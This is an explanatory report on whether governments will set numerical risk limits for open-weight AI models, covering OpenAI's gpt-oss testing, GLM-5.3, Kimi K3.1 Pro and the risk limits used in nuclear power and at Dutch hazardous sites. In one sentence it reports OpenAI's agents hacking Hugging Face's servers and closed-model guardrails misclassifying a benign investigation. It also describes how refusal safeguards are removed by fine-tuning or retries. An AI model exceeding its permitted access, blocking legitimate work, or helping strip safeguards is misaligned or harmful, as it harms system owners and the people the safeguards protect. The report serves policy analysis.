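# Will Any Government or International Body Set a Numerical Limit on the Risk of Open-Weight AI Models?

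## What a numerical limit on open-weight risk would be

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek and Moonshot in China publish models this way, and OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind do so for some of their models. Each developer decides whether to release a model by testing it and judging, mostly in words, whether it could help someone do serious harm. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft state in figures how much risk they will accept. Whether a government or international body will do the same for open-weight models depends partly on what counts as a numerical limit on risk. AI laws already contain numbers that look like such limits but serve other purposes.

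### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes them as the result of a very resource-intensive process and as the component that defines how the model behaves. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay under the company's control, and users send their requests through an interface. Users of an open-weight model have the weights themselves. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", since many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or code, so outsiders can run and change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

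Users who have the file can run the model on their own hardware without sending data to anyone. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose), compress it to fit a smaller machine, or study its internals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) attributes easier research, more competition and a wider say in how models behave to these freedoms, among other benefits. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, used some to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked its servers. It did so because guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified its investigation as an attack, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

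A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, repair safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, although Meta's licence forbade such use.

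The developer also cannot take the release back. It can ask hosting sites to remove the file, but people who have downloaded it can keep their copies and pass them on. A limit that applied only after publication would therefore have almost no effect. An aviation authority can ground a type of aircraft after a crash, but the decision to publish weights is made once, before release. Any risk estimate behind that decision has to cover whatever users may later do to the model, including removing its safeguards and connecting it to tools that do not exist yet.

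### Risk compared with what?

Proliferation risk is the expected harm from dangerous capabilities spreading, here through published weights, to people who could not otherwise use them. Much of the difficulty in estimating it is judging what those people could do without the model. A language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but publishing the model adds little risk if the same information is easy to find with a web search.

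Kapoor and colleagues built their framework around this comparison. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. Their method has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the people who might carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how easily new defences could counter that added risk, and sets out the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six could not, on their own, show an increase in risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

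Estimates of marginal risk differ sharply between threats. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had had such tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts produce images of a specific person, and some of the models run on a phone. The judgment on software flaws is now dated. In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, in two closed models, and a comparison made before those jumps is weak evidence about an open model that matches them.

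The added risk also depends on the baseline. A release may add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, but almost none compared with last month's open model. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including a closed release of the same model, and they warn against assuming that closed safeguards work. They also say the framework cannot settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk and doesn't account for dangers nobody has thought of yet. Someone who followed all six steps would know roughly how much risk a release adds, but would still need a threshold to decide whether that is too much.

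### Compute, capability and risk

Regulators and companies use "threshold" for three different things. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a Centre for the Governance of AI paper, separates them by what they measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Computation is easy to count and to forecast before training starts, so it is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. But it is a poor measure of danger, and Koessler and colleagues argue against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

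A capability threshold is a level of ability at which safeguards or restrictions become necessary, such as the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers' own safety policies rely mostly on these thresholds. Ability is more closely related to harm than computation is, and testers can examine it directly.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. For example, Koessler and colleagues quote an American aviation standard that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they sketch a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage may rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. Because the template limits an increase, it is a limit on marginal risk.

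A capability threshold cannot stand in for a risk threshold, because the same capability can lead to different amounts of harm. To take invented figures, suppose a model raises a group's chance of carrying out a biological attack by one percentage point, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people. If two groups a year make the attempt, the model adds 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 expected deaths a year. If twenty groups try, it adds 200. Testers would measure the same capability in both cases. The risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well hospitals and police are prepared. A regulator who fixes the permitted capability therefore accepts some expected harm without saying, or perhaps knowing, how much. Koessler and colleagues add that capability thresholds set without reference to risk may permit more danger from one kind of weapon than from another.

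The term "risk threshold" does not always refer to a limit on risk. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used it for levels defined by what a model can do, which Koessler and colleagues reclassify as capability thresholds. Some acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding that a risk is low enough to proceed, contain no figure. Examples are "proceed only if the risk is low" and a requirement to use the best available technology.

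Risk thresholds have a serious weakness because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. For now, Koessler and colleagues would use them to inform decisions, mainly about where to set capability thresholds, but not to dictate those decisions. They still regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. Even with unreliable estimates, a risk threshold is the only one of the three that specifies how much harm is acceptable.

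### A law full of numbers

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, contains figures that could easily be mistaken for limits on risk. *California SB 53* (2025), available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, applies to "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

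The figure of 50 people determines which disasters a large developer has to consider, but it isn't a limit on risk because no probability is attached to it. "Foreseeable and material" describes likelihood only in words, and no clause sets a level of catastrophic risk above which a developer must withhold a model. Large developers must define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, publish the framework that contains them and follow it, so two companies could choose very different levels of caution and both comply.

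The act covers open-weight releases, because its definition of deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification and copying. It also contains a version of the marginal-risk idea. Information that a model outputs does not count towards catastrophic risk if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. This baseline is stricter than the one Kapoor and colleagues use, because a developer can cite a textbook or a website but not a rival's model that already gives the same answer.

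### Four tests

A threshold counts as an agreed numerical limit on open-weight risk if it meets four conditions:

1. It is a number.
2. It measures risk, meaning both the likelihood and the severity of harm.
3. It applies to open-weight releases.
4. A government or an international body has adopted it.

A numerical range would meet the first condition, but words such as "severe" or "intolerable" would not. A death toll without a probability fails the second, as does a probability without a defined harm. A limit on all powerful models would meet the third without a special rule for open weights, provided it did not exempt models with published weights or cover only services that a company hosts. The fourth excludes companies' own policies, researchers' proposals and drafts still under discussion. Both official guidance and statutes count as adoption.

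Suppose a national regulator prohibited developers from publishing a model's weights if doing so would raise the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people by over one in 100,000, compared with the models and tools already available. This rule would pass the tests for a numerical limit because it sets a number, combines likelihood with severity, applies to published weights, and has been adopted by a government. The tests don't assess the rule's quality, and it might still be a bad one. Nobody may be able to estimate so small a probability, and the rule doesn't cap the combined risk of many releases. If a hundred releases each added the maximum, and each was measured against a baseline that included its predecessors, together they would raise the yearly probability by one in 1,000 without any developer breaking the rule.

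Suppose an international body bans developers from publishing the weights of any model that used more than 10^26 operations in training and scores above 60 percent on a virology exam, on the ground that such models create an unacceptable risk of an attack killing more than 1,000 people. This rule would not pass, even though it contains three numbers. The first measures computation, the second measures capability, and the third is a severity with no likelihood attached. The body calls the risk "unacceptable" instead of stating a probability that would be too high. In other respects the rule is tougher than one that sets a probability, since an exam score is much easier to check. It would pass if the body also adopted the probability from which it derived the 60 percent mark, because a risk threshold can govern releases indirectly, through the capability level it helps to set.

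### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index, and AISI found a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. When a closed model shows a dangerous new ability, governments may therefore have less than half a year before a similar model can be downloaded, which is little time to start negotiating over how much risk is acceptable. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that there was no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Industry opinion is also divided. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. A numerical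 limit need not be a prohibition, since developers could still publish any model whose risk fell below it.

On 21 September 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The call asks governments to develop and coordinate "common standards", and proposes exploring an international institution that could convene states when models cross "capability thresholds". It gives no figure for capability or risk. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Straits Times's *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked a summit in Barbados for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*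 (2026). These requests are more modest than a shared numerical limit, but such a limit would need comparable assessments and common terminology, because governments cannot hold releases to the same figure if their assessors measure different things.

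## How developers decide whether to publish weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and a detailed account of its safety tests. This is the best documented case-by-case assessment of an open-weight release. OpenAI had no agreed figure for acceptable risk, so it decided for itself what question to ask, which tests to run and what standard to apply. Developers who released stronger models in 2026 made different choices.

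### The question OpenAI asked

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker can retrain. They therefore asked how dangerous someone could deliberately make gpt-oss.

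To find out, they trained the larger model as an attacker might, first to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Removing the refusals was easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

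Wallace and colleagues judged the results in two ways, one of which was to compare them with a fixed level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model reaches "High" capability in biology if it gives novices enough uplift, compared with what they could do without it, to create a known biological threat. OpenAI defines this capability threshold in words.

The other comparison was with models that people could already use. Wallace and colleagues chose three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in previous releases, because a developer can do little about a model once its weights are out.

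### What the tests found

OpenAI also compared the biology scores with those of human experts. The results below come from its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and "all models" includes the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss.

| Test | Human score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong PhD expert, 80% for the experts' consensus answers | All models beat the first mark, none beat the second |
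| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | All models scored higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the consensus | All models scored lower than both |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong PhD expert | All models scored lower |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | None | No model completed one unaided |

The models had extensive knowledge of biology but were worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed. The extra training barely improved their hacking. Wallace and colleagues found that every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and stopping too early.

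Later accounts differ on whether the study found any added biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model on the know-how test and describes other open models as comparable. This could suggest that the release added no risk, but the result comes from one test. Across the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues found that their maliciously trained version was generally the most capable open model. It was level with Kimi K2 on know-how and slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on published protocols. On unpublished protocols, even the version without the malicious training scored higher than the other open models by a statistically significant margin. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the malicious version averaged about three to five points more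 than DeepSeek R1.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. In the model card, the developer answers "no" to a narrower question, whether the release would *significantly* advance what open models can do in biology.

Even the small increase is uncertain. Some of the tests have error ranges several points wide. Wallace and colleagues also gave the malicious training only to gpt-oss, not to the open models they compared it with. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same training, in which case gpt-oss added less than the measured increase.

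### Who decided, and by what standard

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in biology or hacking, even after the malicious training. OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the testing organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent, and gave its reasons for rejecting the other three. This is more outside scrutiny than most releases get, but the reviewers advised on the method, and OpenAI decided whether to publish the weights.

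OpenAI's standard applies to open-weight releases, but it fails the other three tests for an agreed numerical limit. The percentages in the table measure how well a model does in an exam. The published assessment doesn't estimate how many people might attempt a biological attack, how much more likely they would be to succeed with the model's help, or how many people they might kill. Wallace and colleagues describe the final judgment on risk as a holistic process that also considers threat models and available safeguards. Another company could weigh the same scores differently and decide not to publish.

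Few developers produce much evidence about the risks of publishing their weights. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. It argues that existing evaluation practices, largely designed for closed models, overlook risks specific to published weights, and it proposes four criteria for evaluations in proportion to those risks. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none. If a regulator adopted a numerical limit tomorrow, many developers would not have done the testing needed to show whether their models were within it.

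### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 but said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI says this ability "developed faster than we expected". The ability was at least partly deliberate, since Axios reports that Z.AI had let the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments.

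In Z.AI's own tests, the model came close to the best closed systems in some respects. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, Z.AI reported 84.5% for its model and 83.8% for Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, Z.AI's model was well behind, with 54.4% against 78.0%. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports these figures. It also quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, who said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights.

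During the delay, selected security partners could use the model while Z.AI tested it and strengthened its safeguards. This gave the partners a head start in finding and repairing flaws. The benefit of the safeguards is less clear. Z.AI added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave those systems out. Z.AI also trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but users can undo this kind of training. According to Axios, Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after publication.

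Z.AI gave an approximate release date before finishing its assessment. That suggests it was using the tests more to improve the safeguards than to decide whether to publish. The weights came out after about two weeks, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*.

Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 itself. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model could find flaws and build complete attacks from them, and that testers could weaken its refusals while it still performed most normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in the argument, but its finding about refusals agrees with what OpenAI found with gpt-oss a year earlier, when OpenAI was preparing to publish weights itself.

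### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the hacking material

Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, less capable of hacking before anyone could download it. During development, the company noticed that hacking content and exercises in finding security flaws had ended up in the model's training material. It removed them from two stages of training and kept the general coding material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

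Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a similar version trained without these precautions. The unrestricted version scored 90.5% on the company's internal hacking test, and the released version scored 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The score therefore rose by 48 points from one model to the next instead of 57.5, which means the filtering removed about a sixth of the increase. Filtering may not be able to reduce hacking skill much further without making the model worse at programming, because finding a flaw in software takes much the same understanding as writing it.

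Moonshot also says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. "Absolute frontier" appears to mean the best model of any kind, including closed ones. If so, Moonshot could publish a model far better at hacking than any it had published before, as long as a closed model was better still. The rule contains no number and is about capability rather than risk, though its wording might suggest a risk threshold.

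### Which safeguards last

Moonshot's method is less convenient than Z.AI's because a developer has to apply it during training and accept some loss of ability. However, it may still work after the weights are published. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so an attacker only has to remove the refusals, whereas an attacker has to put the knowledge back if the developer filtered it out of the training data.

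*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is the main research paper in favour of this approach. They report that filtering the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. The gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues offers some indirect support. They had to collect specialist biology data for their malicious training, and they note that assembling some of it took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. An attacker trying to restore missing knowledge faces a similar task, whereas removing a model's refusals requires no knowledge of biology.

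OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss. But in the same study, Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this cut. Reducing the amount of data on a subject may therefore achieve little, even if removing the most dangerous material works. Filtering also can't stop a model from looking things up, and earlier OpenAI research had found that web browsing substantially improved models' scores on tests of biological risk.

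The drop from 90.5% to 81% measures how filtering affected Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot trained it, not how much of the lost ability someone could restore with further training. Measuring that would take an experiment like OpenAI's, with a team trying to train the hacking skills back in.

Government testers put little trust in refusals as a safeguard on open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting prompts meant to bypass its safeguards. It added that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist prompts. TechInformed reports that British and American testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list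 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safe and say research on suitable tools is limited.

### How far open models trail

If safeguards on open models are weak, the time between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar ability matters because defenders can use it to prepare. For its July 2026 estimate of this gap in hacking, AISI gave models 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task. The open model GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

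AISI also used longer exercises that simulate a whole attack. One has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this exercise as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. This result and the earlier one give the range of four to seven months. In tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

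AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders that a real attacker would face. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking, which matches the results of the short tasks. It rated the model's overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

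In July AISI could not tell whether open models would repeat the large advances it had seen in two closed models in April. Within weeks there was some evidence that they would. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, the open model GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on flaws in part of the Chrome browser almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models. Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. On other measures, GLM-5.3 was still clearly behind the closed models of the same month.

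### "No worse than what is already available"

OpenAI and Moonshot both relied partly on a comparison with existing models. Used as an acceptance criterion, this comparison would allow a developer to publish a model if it is no more dangerous than what people can already get.

There is a good argument for publishing a model's weights when an equally capable model is already public. An attacker who can't get the new model will download the old one, so withholding it prevents almost no harm and deprives researchers and defenders of something useful. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI and Z.AI, accepts this reasoning but warns that comparing models on the day of release cannot establish how much harm later modifications may cause.

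The argument depends on the two models being equal in the ways that matter to an attacker, and test scores don't measure all of those. Wallace and colleagues concede that they ignored how easy each model is to run and retrain. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so many more people can run it than a model that needs a rack of specialised chips. Price also differs between models. AISI estimated that one of its long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

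Which models count as available also matters. OpenAI used o3 with its refusals removed to estimate what an attacker might get from the closed model by tricking it. This estimate is cautious, but using it as the baseline makes an open release look less significant, since few attackers would get that much from a service that monitors its users and can ban them. Moonshot's "absolute frontier" goes further if it includes models such as Mythos 5, which the public can't use at all. A rule that uses closed models as the baseline lets open models keep becoming more capable indefinitely, a few months behind the closed frontier.

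A baseline made up only of open models can change as new models are released, as it did while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. OpenAI first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1. SecureBio's assessment used the same baseline and found that the maliciously trained gpt-oss generally did better. After Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The two other companies' releases had strengthened the case for publishing gpt-oss, even though it had not become any safer.

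Applied strictly, the rule would prevent any open model from exceeding the best one before it. In practice, developers allow some increase. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier "significantly", and its error ranges were several points wide, so it could hardly have detected a small advance. Many small advances can add up to a large one.

To take invented figures, suppose that a group of novices attempting a certain kind of attack has a 2% chance of success with the best open model available. Developers agree that a new model is acceptable if it raises the chance by no more than a quarter of its current value. Ten developers in turn publish models that go right up to this limit. The chance of success, in percent, rises as follows:

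2.0 → 2.5 → 3.1 → 3.9 → 4.9 → 6.1 → 7.6 → 9.5 → 11.9 → 14.9 → 18.6

Every release passes, yet after the tenth the group is more than nine times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. Each release raises the chance by a quarter, so the increases grow from half a percentage point for the first release to 3.7 points for the tenth, which is more than the entire starting chance. If the developers had instead allowed a fixed half-point increase each time, the chance would have risen more slowly, to 7%, but that rule also sets no limit on the total.

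Real open models have improved faster than this at hacking, at least by test scores. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives ExploitBench scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 54.4% for GLM-5.3. The weights of all three came out between mid-June and the end of August 2026. Kimi K3 scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points higher than Kimi K3. Measured against a fixed June baseline, the rise was 30 points in under three months. Test scores are not probabilities of harm, and converting one to the other is a separate problem that probability models are meant to solve.

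Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of small increases in capability could bring open models to High capability or beyond. OpenAI's own assessment included an absolute limit, since gpt-oss had to stay below High regardless of what its competitors had published.

In the invented series, a fixed limit could work the same way. Suppose the developers compared every model with the original 2% and refused to publish any that raised the chance to more than five percentage points above that. They would publish the first five and withhold the sixth, which would bring the chance to 7.6%. But if one developer published the sixth model anyway, the others could reasonably say that withholding theirs no longer protected anyone. A company can set a fixed limit for itself, as OpenAI did, but the limit will keep a capability from the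 public only if every developer able to build such a model observes it.

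## How nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants got numerical limits

National regulators have set numerical limits on the risk from reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and competing companies work to the same figures. International scientific bodies played a larger part in setting radiation dose limits and climate targets. Agreeing on a limit often took a decade or more. Most of the limits guide decisions but do not bind companies.

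### The American reactor goals

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public and left regulators to define it. For two decades, they made cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, without estimating how likely an accident was. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a numerical criterion in 1967, but no method existed for calculating the risk of the main American reactor type until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes what followed.

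The method breaks an accident into steps and estimates how likely each one is. In an invented example, a plant loses its outside electricity once in ten years and then needs at least one of two diesel generators to keep the reactor core cool. Each generator fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the plant loses all power 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. No plant has run long enough to confirm that figure directly, but engineers can observe how often generators fail.

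The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 gave the idea political support. Within two months the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended numerical goals, and in 1980 it drafted a trial set. The NRC held two workshops, published a proposal in 1982 and tested a revised version for two years. It adopted the final goals in August 1986, seven years after the committee's recommendation and 11 years after the Reactor Safety Study.

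The goals are stated in words, but two numerical objectives define them. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. For example, if other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the first objective allows a yearly risk of one in two million.

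Checking a plant against these objectives requires estimating where radiation would go and whom it would kill. The NRC therefore also uses figures that depend only on the plant. In 1990 it endorsed a benchmark under which the chance of core damage, overheating that can melt a reactor's fuel, should be less than one in 10,000 per year of operation. Under a companion benchmark, the containment building should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents. To continue the example, suppose one nearby resident in 20 would die if the core were damaged and the containment failed. The yearly risk to a resident would be 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/20, or one in two million, which just meets the objective.

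NRC staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough and whether a new requirement would improve safety substantially. None of these figures is a condition for a licence, because the NRC decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain for that. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar indirect role for AI risk thresholds.

The NRC's 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation, but it did not define a large release. Staff later found that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. They gave up trying to define the term in 1993, with the NRC's approval.

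### Two limits in Britain

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published its approach to nuclear risk in 1988 and revised it in 1992. In the version Koessler and colleagues cite, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these two limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites. The limits are based on comparisons with other risks that people run, while risk estimates for a particular reactor depend on the same kind of failure data as in America.

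An operator below the upper limit must therefore still reduce its risk where it can do so cheaply. If its estimated risk is one in 100,000 and a cheap valve would halve it, the operator should fit the valve. An AI developer under a similar rule would have to take cheap precautions even when its model was already within the limit.

HSE later extended the approach to other industries. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that a consultation on the change drew more than 150 responses, most of them favourable. HSE did not apply the same figures everywhere, because it considered some hazards more readily acceptable than others. The figures guide the regulator's own decisions. Brightmine's *R2P2*, a summary for employers, notes that HSE's document explains how HSE reaches its judgments, not what companies need to do.

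### The Dutch limit around hazardous sites

The Dutch government went further and made one of its figures binding. Its decree on hazardous sites, the *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), limits the yearly chance that an accident at a site would kill a person who stayed outdoors and unprotected at a given spot all year. The limit is one in a million for homes, schools and hospitals. For less sensitive buildings, such as small shops and sports halls, the same figure is a guide.

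Analysts calculate the risk around a site and draw a line on a map where it equals one in a million. If a home is inside the line when a company applies for a licence, the company must add safety measures. The authorities must refuse any new homes inside the line. *Indicators for Assessing the Quantitative Effects of External Safety Policy* (van Steen, Biemans and colleagues, 2013) describes both procedures. The decree is addressed to the local and regional authorities that issue permits, so it binds companies through their licences.

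This limit took about 20 years to become law. The government first set risk standards for liquefied petroleum gas in the early 1980s, then extended them to other hazards. In 1993 a minister promised a decree as soon as possible, but officials disagreed for years about which level of government should set the standards and how far the standards should restrict building. The cabinet sped up the work after an explosion at a fireworks depot devastated part of Enschede in 2000. As with Three Mile Island, a disaster made governments more willing to adopt figures that had already been proposed.

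The limit applies to each site separately. Van Steen and colleagues examined an industrial area near Rotterdam with about 30 hazardous sites, each surrounded by a zone where its risk exceeded one in a million. Many of these zones overlapped. A house just outside several of them could face a combined risk above one in a million even though every site complied. Similarly, if a limit applied to each open-weight release separately, the combined risk from several releases could exceed it even though every release complied.

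### Why large accidents get a stricter limit

A limit on individual risk is the same whether ten people or ten thousand live near a plant. Dutch authorities therefore also consider group risk, the yearly chance that one accident kills at least a given number of people. On a graph, the permitted chance forms a curve that falls as the number of deaths rises. If N is the number of deaths, the curve for hazardous sites follows the formula:

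permitted yearly frequency = 0.001 ÷ N²

For 10 deaths, the limit is 0.001 ÷ 100 = 0.00001. For 100 deaths, it is 0.001 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000001.

| Deaths in one accident, at least | Permitted yearly frequency | Equivalent to once in | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.0000001 | 10 million years | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 1 billion years | 0.000001 |

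Because the formula squares the number of deaths, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer. If the formula divided by N alone, the accident would have to be only ten times rarer, and the last column would stay constant. The square reflects a judgment that one accident with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each, perhaps because it overwhelms hospitals and disrupts a whole community. The NRC's advisory committee proposed a milder version in 1980, but the American goals of 1986 contain no such curve.

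The choice would matter a great deal for AI because much of the concern is about rare attacks with many victims. If a regulator used the Dutch formula, the maximum frequency allowed for an attack that kills 1,000 people would be a millionth of that for an attack that kills one.

The Dutch group-risk figures never had the same legal force as the individual limit. The explanatory note in the Staatsblad, the official gazette, calls them a guide value not set in law, because a fixed norm would have been hard to apply in local plans. Authorities had to compare a site's group risk with the curve and justify their decision, addressing how people could escape and how emergency services would respond. A later decree in the Staatsblad (2013) used a curve of the same shape for transport routes but allowed frequencies ten times higher for each kilometre of route.

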